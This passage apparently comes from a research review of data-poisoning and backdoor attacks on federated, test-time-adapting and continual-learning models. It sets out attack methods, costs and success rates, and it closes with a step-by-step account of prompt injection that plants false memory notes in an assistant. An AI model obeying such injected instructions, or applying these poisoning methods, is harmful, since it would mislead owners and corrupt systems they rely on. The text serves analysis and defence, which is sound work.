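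The server therefore can't measure an update's length and shrink it, and it can't take a median without a new protocol. The devices could apply the cap themselves, but a device that the attacker controls can ignore it. In principle, each device could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the cap. Sun and colleagues mentioned such proofs in 2019 but said that making them efficient enough was still a research problem.

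### How many compromised devices is realistic?

By 2021 many papers on attacks and defences assumed that the attacker controlled between 20% and 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this was unrealistic for deployed systems. Google's keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones.

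Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a large network of hijacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. He would then have to stay hidden from security software and keep up with frequent changes to the training program. Anyone able to do all that could earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of devices if he only supplies false data, and 0.01% if he writes the updates himself. For Gboard, even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

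Random selection also protects the model. If 0.01% of devices are malicious and the server picks 50 a round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious device. The researchers tested their own improved attacks within these limits, on up to 34,000 simulated devices. With a simple cap, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of devices compromised in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, the capped model lost less than five percentage points of accuracy. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was enough to weaken attacks that used only false data.

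*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) supports the earlier findings on false data. Poisoning the data on up to 5% of devices had a negligible effect on accuracy. Even when 40% of devices were poisoned, the effect was minor if only a quarter of each device's samples were false.

The case that a capped average protects against a general loss of accuracy seems strong. Shejwalkar and colleagues also claimed that plain averaging, which they said was the only method used in practice, is highly robust, but that claim is weaker. A single malicious update can wreck a model that uses plain averaging, so safety depends on the server hardly ever picking a malicious device. They mention that real systems may pick up to 5,000 devices a round. If 0.01% of devices were compromised, about 39% of rounds that size would include at least one. They also scored each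 attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that did well and was then wrecked could still score well. Their results for handwritten characters are also inconsistent. They report in the introduction that an attacker who writes the updates from 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy by ten points, but in a later section they put the loss at about two.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also left out backdoors and concentrated on attacks that make the model worse for everyone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 devices in 80,000 for their backdoor, or 0.01%, which is the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The server in the backdoor test would have picked one of those devices only about once in 100 rounds, but one successful round can be enough. But the server used no cap, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a cap would have made the attack much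 harder.

### Smaller fleets and fake devices

If a factory owner has 1,000 vibration monitors learning together, one captured monitor is 0.1% of the fleet, ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for attackers who write updates.

An attacker who can enrol fake devices may not need to capture real ones. *MPAF* (2022) pointed out that one computer can run many simulated phones that join the training as if they were real. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that real systems keep fake devices out, and said that a company that couldn't keep them out should fix that before deploying federated learning.

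Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection. (Houmansadr also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*.) They are more worried about products such as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers, many of which criminals have already hijacked. They assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1, and that only one in 100 runs the learning application and holds real data. To get 100 useful devices, the attacker has to rent 10,000. It's cheaper to find a few useful ones, train an image generator on their data, and give the synthetic images to fake participants set up on the other rented devices.

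They tested this on photographs, using 1,000 devices, a tight cap, and an attacker who controlled 10% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured 86.6% accuracy in a similar set-up without an attack.

| The attacker's devices | Assumed cost | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 captured, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 captured, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
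| 5 captured, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 captured | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The median did worse against a larger attack. With 20% of participants malicious, five captured devices and 244 fake ones reduced accuracy to 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Both groups agree that an attacker with 10% of the participants does serious damage. They disagree about who could get 10%, which depends mostly on the fleet's size and who may join it. A tenth of a thousand-camera system costs a few hundred dollars at Mozaffari and colleagues' prices, but a tenth of a billion-phone system would cost more than $100 million. The $1 price is an assumption, as is the operator's willingness to let any camera with the right software take part. A maker who gives each monitor its own cryptographic key at the factory could exclude fake monitors, but not captured ones.

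The numbers used in newer attack papers are not much closer to those in *Back to the Drawing Board*. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which the malicious devices don't need to coordinate. It simulates a realistic 10,000 devices with 1% picked each round, but between 1% and 30% of the devices are malicious, at least 100 times the proposed limit for such attacks. A server that keeps a small trusted dataset can stop the attack. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) describes a way to disguise existing attacks so that they pass defences more often. With 10% of devices malicious, it found smaller gains when the server picked only some of the devices each round, as Shejwalkar and colleagues would have predicted. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which one malicious device creates many fake ones, so an attacker can easily control a large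 share of the devices wherever enrolment is open.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than an attack in which several devices send poisoned updates over many rounds. To catch the multi-round attack, a server might look for devices that behave oddly over time.

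### Devices that appear only now and then

A server that monitors each device over time needs repeated observations, but phones and sensors are often switched off, out of range or saving power. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculated how serious this problem is for small language models trained on such devices. A device that takes part in each round with probability q appears on average qT times in T rounds. With q = 0.2 and T = 20, that is four times, and a detector that needs at least five appearances could not assess about 63% of the devices.

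The number of appearances it needs depends on how far the attacker's updates stand out. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 80% of malicious devices, Behfar and Mortier's formula gives

appearances needed ≈ 7.8 × (noise / bias)²

Here "bias" is the shift that the attacker adds, and "noise" is the ordinary variation between a device's updates. If the two are equal, the detector needs a device to appear eight times. If the noise is three times as large as the bias, it needs about 71 appearances. Phones in large systems typically appear far fewer than eight times. Sun and colleagues described a typical system as having 10 million phones, with 100 to 1,000 picked each round. Even at 1,000 a round, the average phone would appear once in 10,000 rounds.

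Behfar and Mortier therefore compare models instead of devices. The server trains several copies of the model at once, each on a random and partly overlapping selection of devices. It then measures how far apart the copies' weights are and how differently they perform on test prompts. A copy that differs unusually from the others probably had malicious devices in its selection. The server can restore an earlier version of that copy and look for the devices responsible.

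They tested this with 100 simulated devices against two other detectors: an adaptation of Flanders, which follows updates over time, and a check for unusually long updates. They scored each by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When each device took part in a fifth of the rounds, the three-model comparison scored between 0.75 and 0.9 against backdoors. Flanders fell to about 0.55, and the length check scored 0.65 to 0.7.

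The result is promising, but the test was very small. The training data were a handful of sentence openings, such as "Once upon a time", with three trigger phrases. Flanders also did little better when devices took part more often, although in theory it should have, so its poor score may be partly due to how the researchers adapted it. They compressed each update to 128 numbers and filled gaps in a device's history by repeating its latest update.

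The comparison of models did badly against slow drift, in which malicious devices add a small bias every round. Its AUC was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In separate runs with 5% of devices malicious, the server quarantined models in only one run, which was a slow-drift attack. The backdoor attacks caused some alerts but no confirmed isolation.

The theory suggests why a careful attacker might escape detection. Poisoning increases the distance between copies because some receive more malicious updates than others, but the effect is small when few devices are malicious. If 5% of devices are malicious and their bias is as large as the normal spread of honest updates, the expected squared distance between two copies rises by less than 5%. If those devices all send identical updates, they also remove some of the ordinary variation, and the distance falls slightly.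 Behfar and Mortier concede in an appendix that poisoning doesn't always increase the distance, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

Comparing models may still work better with secure aggregation than the other defences do, because it needs only the total of the updates to each copy. Behfar and Mortier's server does collect individual updates, which it uses to trace the devices responsible for an attack. If it received only totals, it could still reject a suspicious copy, but it would have to identify those devices from the record of which devices trained each copy.

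## From 2021: models that adjust to each batch of input

Federated phones wait for a server to combine their updates, but some models change much sooner because they adjust to the inputs they are judging. Engineers call this test-time adaptation. Suppose a maker trains a roadside camera to recognise vehicles in clear weather, and then fog makes every image pale and blurred. No maker can collect training images for every kind of weather, lighting and dirty lens, but the camera soon has plenty of foggy images of its own. Test-time adaptation uses them to adjust the model while the camera is in use, without the original training data.

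Nobody has labelled those images, so the camera has no correct answers to compare with its own. If an adjustment makes the camera less accurate, it has no direct way to detect the drop in accuracy.

### Two ways to adjust a model

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a standard scale. Each layer computes

output = γ × (value − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

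where γ and β are weights learned in training. An ordinary model also keeps the mean and standard deviation of its training images. Fog changes the values, so the old mean and standard deviation no longer fit. The simplest form of test-time adaptation measures both again on each batch of, say, 200 images. This puts the foggy images back on roughly the scale that the rest of the network was trained for. The model then discards these statistics and measures new ones for the next batch.

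An attacker who supplies part of the batch can distort its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the honest values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts a fifth of the batch by five units. The mean of the whole batch moves by 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the standard deviation rises to about 2.2. An honest value of 2, which should stay at 2 after normalisation, becomes (2 − 1) / 2.2, or about 0.45. The other honest values are distorted too, and all of them pass to the next layer.

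The other common form also changes a few weights. TENT, short for "test entropy minimization", measures new statistics for each batch and then adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to one possible answer. If the model gives 60% to "car" and 40% to "van", the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. TENT changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch. This often improves accuracy, but 90% for "van" has the same entropy as 90% for "car", so TENT can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer. The new weights carry over to the next batch, which makes them learned state.

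### Malicious images beside honest ones

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that an attacker can change the label a model gives somebody else's image without touching that image. He adds a few images of his own to the same batch, with their pixels adjusted so that the adapted model gives the victim's image the label he wants. He has to know the model's current weights and see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but he doesn't need to know which adaptation method the model uses.

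The researchers tested six methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, three standard collections of photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage. On ImageNet-C, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 produced the chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials, whichever method the model used. On CIFAR-10-C, 10 malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and it took 40 to succeed in more than 80%.

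An attacker could also try to raise the error rate across the whole batch. In a model that only measured new statistics, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on benign ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79%. The malicious images don't have to look strange. When the researchers disguised the changes as falling snow in a batch of snowy photographs, 20 such images still succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials.

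If the model only measures new statistics, the harm ends with the batch. The attack resembles evasion in that respect, but inspecting the victim's image would reveal no tampering. Models that also changed their weights were only slightly harder to attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not be able to see the benign images.

### Damage that carries over

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that harm a model's performance on later inputs. The attacker can only submit images and cannot see the model's weights or answers, but knows the adaptation method and has images similar to the training data. The attacker can therefore train a stand-in model and use it to design poisoned images that may also work on the real model.

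DUA, one of the four methods attacked, adapts to one image at a time and keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics. Ten poisoned images cut a DUA model's accuracy on undamaged photographs from 76.20% to 41.83%. The poisoned images were photographs with random noise added, so the attacker didn't need a stand-in model to make them.

DUA's update rule helps explain why ten images were enough. The first image gets a weight of about 10% in the running averages, and the weight falls with each image towards 0.5%. With these settings, the first ten images make up about 55% of the averages, compared with about 5% for ten images that arrive after the weight has settled. An attacker who reaches the model soon after it starts can therefore influence the averages much more than one who reaches it later.

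Attacking TENT took far more poisoned images. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images, one model's accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points on foggy images and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. When a fifth of the inputs were poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the kind of image.

Clean images could largely repair the damage from earlier poisoned ones but did little to protect against later ones. In a test with simulated glass blur, a DUA model scored 58% without any adaptation. Its accuracy reached about 66% after 500 clean images, whether 50 or 500 poisoned ones had come before them, but ended at 44% when 500 poisoned images followed 500 clean ones. The other methods followed a similar pattern. Cong and colleagues describe recovery as inevitable, though they note that a temporary loss of accuracy could still cause an accident. Recovery also requires the attacker to stop,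 as it did for the jammed Wi-Fi cards.

### A weaker attacker

Su, Li and colleagues argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) that both earlier studies had given the attacker unrealistic powers. Wu and colleagues let him see the current weights and other people's images, while Cong and colleagues let him send all his poisoned batches before any benign input arrived. Under the stricter rules, he knows only the model's original weights, which are often public, and the model's answers to his own inputs. His poisoned batches arrive between benign ones, so they can do harm only through changes that the model keeps.

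The table gives error rates on honest CIFAR-10-C images. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which ignores uncertain inputs | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR, which also favours weights that tolerate small changes | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
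| CoTTA, which learns through a slowly changing copy | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| ROID, which keeps blending in the original model | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Under the stricter rules, the older attacks were much less effective, but lasting damage to TENT was still possible. The new attack that harmed TENT most used images for which the model spread its probability over every answer except the right one. Uncertain inputs like these cause large changes in the weights. For methods that ignore uncertain inputs, Su and colleagues designed images that made the model confident in a wrong answer. These images did the most harm to EATA and SAR. CoTTA and ROID barely suffered from any of the attacks.

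Results on the other two datasets differed on whether adapting was better than staying fixed. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attack raised TENT's error rate from 63% to 78%, still below the 82% of a model that didn't adapt. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT did worse than the fixed model even without an attacker, with an error rate of 60% against 46%.

The more restricted attacker was still powerful in other ways. He supplied half of all the inputs and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the limit in one of Wu and colleagues' tests, where the changes were nearly invisible. He also used the model's answers to keep his own copy of it up to date. The updated copy mattered less, because an attack designed using only the original weights still raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C to 63%.

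### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence against a distorted mean is to use the median instead, as Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MedBN*. In the earlier example, the attacker's values all lie above nearly all the honest ones. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the batch median moves by about 0.32, while the mean moves by 1. More extreme malicious values would not move the median any further.

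With 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, the median cut the success rate of a targeted attack on ImageNet-C from 97.8% to 0.4%. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 66.6% to 69.6%. On CIFAR-10-C, that increase was only 0.3 points, but the protection was weaker. When an attack used 40 malicious images to raise errors across the whole batch, the error rate on the benign images was 22% with the median, compared with 31% with the mean and 15% without an attack.

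One reason may be that Park and colleagues replaced only the mean and still measured spread by squared distances, which extreme values inflate. They also tried the median absolute deviation, the measure that protected ANTIDOTE, and found that it defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

Mixing the old training statistics with the new ones is simpler. With a weight of 60% on the training mean, the attacker's shift of 1 in the example shrinks to 0.4. But if fog shifts every honest value by 5, the model adjusts by only 2. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy suffered only when the weight on the training statistics exceeded 60%. In a model trained to resist deceptive inputs, this weight held the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%. They warn that attacks using more images could still succeed.

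Ignoring uncertain inputs gives limited protection, because an attacker can design malicious inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. Park and colleagues tested two such filters on batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. After filtering, at least 15% of the remaining images were still malicious. A strict filter probably also slows useful adaptation. Su and colleagues used one that lets a ten-class model learn only from images it classifies with roughly 98% confidence, and there may be few of those in new weather.

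Su and colleagues added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. With "altered copies", the model must give consistent answers for changed versions of the same image. With "slow averaging", a second copy of the model takes on only 0.1% of each change and guides the first. With "random resets", each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each step.

| Defences added | Error rate with uncertain poison | Error rate with confident poison |
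|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Filter, altered copies and slow averaging | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| All of these and random resets | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Random resets only | 50.7% | 29.7% |

The filter and altered copies together accounted for most of the benefit, and resets added none when all the other measures were in place. Like expiry in a radio, a reset erases correct learning along with false learning. Slow averaging delays both kinds of learning. If the second copy moves 0.1% of the way toward the first at each step, it needs about 700 steps to cover half of a lasting change in the first.

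The table doesn't show the drawbacks of these defences when nobody attacks. CoTTA, which combines altered copies, slow averaging and resets, made fewer errors than TENT on clean CIFAR-10-C, so any loss of accuracy may be small. The extra computing is harder to avoid, since the device has to process each image several times and store extra copies of the model. A phone could probably handle this, but a microcontroller often could not.

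Cong and colleagues had less success with defences that alter the images. Reducing the number of colours, compressing the files, and randomly resizing and padding the images did not stop their attack. Training the model in advance on poisoned examples did stop it, but reduced ordinary accuracy and made each round of training, which the maker runs before the device ships, take about 13 times as long.

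### Hidden triggers and shared updates

A simple way to detect an attack is to count how often the model gives each answer. If an attacker makes a traffic camera label every car as a van, the number of vans jumps, and the operator may notice even without knowing the correct labels. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) designed an attack to evade this check. It changes the answer only for inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a patch on an object, and keeps the other answers close to normal. These two aims conflicted at almost every step of the design, so the method prioritizes changing the answers for inputs with the trigger.

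They report success rates of around 90% on the same kinds of damaged photographs, and say that the attack withstands existing defences. The attacker knows the original model but doesn't need to see other users' images or know the adaptation method. However, the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the image with the trigger. The attack creates a kind of temporary backdoor in a model that had none when its maker installed it.

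Test-time adaptation can also feed a federated model. In *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each device adapts its model to its own unlabelled inputs and sends the change to the server for averaging. The attacker controls one or a few devices and sees only the shared models that the server sends out. He uses recent shared models to predict the next one, then designs inputs that will do harm after averaging. He also keeps each update within the normal size, so a cap on update size alone wouldn't exclude it. Iftee and colleagues report substantial losses of accuracy on honest devices.

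### From image benchmarks to a camera

All six studies used image benchmarks, and none ran experiments on a deployed device. Most of the attacks change exact pixel values in a file, which is possible if the attacker can upload images to a shared service. If the attacker has to show the changes to a camera instead, distance, angle and lighting alter them. The random noise that misled DUA needs less precision, so it may be easier to imitate in front of a camera, but Cong and colleagues also added it digitally.

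The required share of the batch may be easier to obtain. A camera that takes 30 images a second fills a batch of 200 in under seven seconds and captures ten of those images in a third of a second. But successive images from one camera are nearly identical, whereas the benchmark batches mixed unrelated photographs. An attacker who blocks the view also replaces the unaltered images he wanted the model to misjudge, unless the camera takes them just before or after the blockage and they fall in the same batch. A gateway that pools images from several cameras would suit him better, because he could tamper with one camera's view and affect the answers for the others.

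## From 2023: whether a false lesson lasts

Attacks such as blocking a camera's view or playing a tone at a vibration monitor eventually end. Whether the device then recovers depends on how it stores what it learned. The jammed Wi-Fi cards and most of the poisoned image models recovered once untampered input returned. However, some learning methods are designed to protect old knowledge, and they can preserve false lessons too.

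### How fast a running average recovers

The example vibration monitor gives each new reading a weight of 1%, so 99% of any error remains after each honest update. After n updates,

remaining error = 0.99ⁿ × original error

The error halves after about 69 updates and falls to 1% of its original size after about 458. If an attacker has raised the average from 2 to 2.5 mm/s, 69 ordinary readings bring it down to about 2.25 mm/s.

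The recovery time therefore depends on how often the monitor updates. The error halves in just over a minute at one update a second, but takes ten weeks to halve at one a day. If the guard rejects the genuine readings, as it did after the padding attack, the monitor doesn't recover.

The average recovers because every ordinary reading helps correct it, but ordinary data doesn't correct a backdoor this way. Suppose a traffic camera has learned to label any car with an orange sticker as a van. Ordinary cars have no sticker, so images of them provide no evidence against the false rule. The backdoor fades only if learning about other things happens to change the weights it uses.

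### How continual learning can preserve poison

A neural network that trains on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A camera that trains on winter scenes may get worse at summer ones. Continual learning tries to prevent this while the model trains on a sequence of "tasks", which are batches of data with different content. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, describe how each of the main methods could also preserve a backdoor:

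- Weight protection penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. If a backdoor uses those weights, the penalty protects the backdoor too.
- Replay stores some old examples and mixes them with the new data. A poisoned example in the store trains the model again at each update.
- Expansion adds a module for each task and freezes the older modules. If a module has learned a backdoor, freezing it keeps the backdoor in place.

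Weight protection is closely related to the running average. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a model with a single weight, for which the update is

new weight = (best value for the new data + H × old weight) / (1 + H)

H is the strength of the protection. With H = 99, this is the monitor's rule. With H = 999, a false value takes about 693 updates to halve. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method, sets the protection for each weight separately and makes it strongest for the most important weights, so a false lesson would last longest in those.

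With replay, whether a false lesson lasts depends on how the device replaces its stored examples. Suppose it stores 1,000 examples, ten of them poisoned, and each update replaces a random 5% with clean ones. About half of the poisoned examples are gone after 14 updates. But a store that keeps its oldest examples, so that the model remembers its earliest tasks, also keeps any poisoned ones among them. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that replay does more harm in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together. Later tasks reuse that arrangement and inherit any distortion in it.

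Early attacks mostly tried to make a model forget. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to do this, even with patterns people couldn't see. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, used poisoned data in a new task to damage performance on a chosen earlier task. *PACOL* (2023) found that wrong labels did much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training. It also introduced an attack that leaves the labels unchanged and was harder for data filters to detect.

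### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Guo, Kumar and Tourani tested how long a backdoor lasts. They first tried three existing backdoor attacks on a network that learned five tasks, each with two kinds of object. They inserted the backdoors during the first task. The backdoors worked at first but weakened as the network learned more, and in the researchers' examples they failed after two or three further tasks.

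The researchers then looked for parts of the network that later training barely changes. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons that were important for it and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the random neurons changed by 0.36 on average and those of the important ones by only 0.05. The important neurons changed less because different tasks used mostly different neurons.

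In their "latent" attack, the attacker controls the training of one task and puts the backdoor into those neurons. In the "blind" attack, the attacker doesn't control any training but alters the code that calculates the training error, which reinforces the backdoor in every task. The trigger in the main tests was a small black square in the corner of an image, which the researchers added to 5% of the first task's examples.

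The researchers tested the latent attack on six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image collections. It succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and at least 82% in every combination. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 5% at most. When they put the same backdoor into random neurons, it failed from the second task on. An orange ball in a photograph also worked as a trigger, with success rates of 82% and 86% for the two methods tested.

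These attackers changed the training code or controlled the whole training process for a task, which gave them much more power than somebody standing in front of a sensor. A more likely route to an edge device is a public model or piece of code that the maker downloads and builds into its product. The backdoor would then be present before anyone installed the device.

The tests were also short, with five or ten tasks each. Guo and colleagues report that the attack's success fell by around 1% or 2% per task in the tests that measured this. This loss is small over ten tasks but could add up over several years of weekly updates. The attack got past two existing defences with little loss, but only after the researchers had adjusted it to evade each one.

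### Poisoning a single task

A much weaker attacker can still do lasting damage. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls the data for one task but can't see the model or any other task. The attacker blurs the images and leaves the labels unchanged.

The most interesting version blurs only half of the classes. Suppose the task is to tell cats from deer, and all the cat pictures are blurred. The network can learn to label blurred pictures "cat" and sharp ones "deer" without learning much about either animal. When it later sees a sharp picture of a cat, it labels it "deer". In one test, the network almost never gave a sharp image the label of the blurred class, and gave the other label far too often.

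The table shows final accuracy on ten kinds of object after an attack on the third of five tasks. The sequential model used Learning without Forgetting, a method in which the old model's answers guide new training.

| Training | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together, no attack | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All tasks together, half of one task blurred | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
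| One task after another, no attack | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| One task after another, half of one task blurred | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

In ordinary training, the damage stayed within the poisoned task, but in sequential training it spread to both earlier and later tasks, because the model trained on the poisoned task without any clean examples from the others. Stronger protection of old knowledge reduced the harm to later tasks but increased the harm to earlier ones, probably because the model had retained more that it could lose.

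The attacker has to corrupt nearly all the examples in the targeted classes. Blurring 80% of them instead of 100% made the attack much weaker. Someone who contributes a few pictures to a large collection would find it difficult to corrupt that many, but someone who smears grease on a camera lens could do it easily. Grease would blur every class, though, and in the test shown above, blurring everything cut overall accuracy by less than three points. On a harder collection with 100 classes, it cut accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%. The experiment also used labelled images, which many edge devices don't have.

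### When the saved examples are poisoned

Pawlak and colleagues found that a store of 2,000 clean examples stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks. They point out that their setup guaranteed the store was clean, because only one task was poisoned. A real store might contain poison from an earlier attack.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested a model that learns to recognise new kinds of network attack and replays saved traffic so that it doesn't forget the old kinds. Changing the labels on the saved traffic cut accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053, almost exactly the accuracy they measured with no protection against forgetting. An operator would notice such a complete failure very quickly.

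A backdoor in the store was harder to notice. Its trigger was a pattern in the timing of packets, which an attacker can produce by pacing their traffic. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, while 95% to 100% of the attacks with that timing got through. However, the researchers altered the stored examples directly, so the test represents an intruder with write access better than an attacker who can only send traffic. The test also used recorded network data and didn't run on a small device.

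### A few poisoned tasks or a steady supply

Hu and Duan ask when a model can, in principle, recover from poisoning. They distinguish between an attacker who poisons a fixed number of tasks, no matter how long the device keeps learning, and one who keeps poisoning a fixed share of tasks.

They prove a limit on how well any method that protects weights can resist a persistent attacker. Their proof uses the one-weight model above and an attacker who adds the same amount, Δ, to every task. If the model gives new tasks enough weight to correct a bad starting value, the false tasks will eventually pull it off target by Δ. If it gives them too little weight, it never corrects a bad starting value, even with no attacker. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who adds Δ to one task in five shifts a long-run average by Δ/5, and the error lasts as long as the attack continues. Kloft and Laskov's limit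 for network detectors follows similar reasoning.

The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every case, not that every such attack succeeds. If the attacker adds only bounded random noise that averages to zero, the model can still converge on the right answer. Hu and Duan derive a form of weight protection that speeds up this convergence in a simplified case.

An attacker who stops is easier to deal with, but dilution alone may not be enough, because even a small remaining share of a large false lesson can still matter. Hu and Duan therefore compare each pair of successive model updates, using a calculation that cancels the influence of everything before them. An unusually large result sets off an alarm. The alarm doesn't identify which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the device discards both and returns to the model it had before them.

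If K of T tasks are poisoned, the paper's bound on the remaining squared error is proportional to K²/T. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the device needs four times as many tasks in total to keep the same bound.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The right answer must be the same linear function of the inputs in every task, the attacker must change only the labels, and the defender must know how noisy honest data are. A sensor that measures a fixed quantity might nearly meet these assumptions. A sensor on a wearing bearing would not, because the bearing's normal vibration changes over time. The proof excludes this kind of change, which makes attacks hard to recognise.

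The researchers also tried the method outside those assumptions, on two image collections that they split into 100 tasks. They poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks, and the method detected all ten. On the collection where they trained only a network's last layer, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Replay with clean examples did better than plain EWC in this test, but did much worse when attacks were frequent.

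Ten poisoned tasks in 100 could be either a short campaign or the start of a permanent one. In theory, the two differ in what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, but a real device has to tell them apart much sooner. The full method also stores about 3p² extra numbers for a model with p weights. A tiny model with 1,000 weights would therefore need about 12 megabytes of extra memory, far more than most microcontrollers have. A rougher approximation needs only a few numbers per weight.

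### A test described as being about IoT

The title of *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) comes closest to this subject, as it refers to the internet of things (IoT) and cyber-physical systems (CPS). The attacker in the paper controls a few devices that send data to a central model, and wants the model to classify abnormal data as normal whenever a trigger is present. A small network generates the trigger so that training on it changes the important weights in the same way as training on normal data would.

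When 20% of the normal training examples carried the trigger, the attack's F1 score was about 0.7. The model's F1 score on clean data was 0.93 in the paper's table and 0.91 in its text, compared with 0.94 without an attack. When only 5% of the normal examples carried the trigger, the attack worked less well and was easier to notice, because the clean score fell to 0.87. This is a problem for an attacker who controls only "a few sensors".

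The paper is only indirect evidence about edge devices. Its model trains in the cloud on traffic from an office-style network of 420 machines and 30 servers. The attacker can also see the training error for each example, which someone tampering with a sensor normally couldn't. More importantly, Salish and Kuniyilh argue that the backdoor would persist through later updates but didn't test this. Their experiment has one normal class and one abnormal class, with no long sequence of later tasks in which the backdoor could fade.

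### Notes that an assistant reads back

An assistant on a phone, speaker or household robot can learn by saving short notes about its owner, such as "prefers trains to flights", and adding the relevant ones to the language model's input in later conversations.

An attacker can try to add a note through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that the model will process. This could happen as follows:

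1. The attacker sends the owner a message or document that contains an instruction to remember something false.
2. The owner asks the assistant to summarise it.
3. The model treats the hidden text as a request from the owner, and the assistant saves the note.
4. In a later conversation, the assistant loads the note along with a new question, and the false information affects the answer or action.

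The attack can work because the model receives the owner's request and the attacker's text in the same input and may not reliably distinguish them. The owner may have deleted the original message by the time the note does any harm.

Unlike an error in a running average, a false note doesn't fade with use, because its wording stays the same each time the assistant reads it. If the assistant combines old notes into summaries, the false claim may also survive in a summary after the owner deletes the original. But notes are much easier to inspect than weights. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a list of weights, while an owner who reads "prefers trains to flights" can tell whether it's true.

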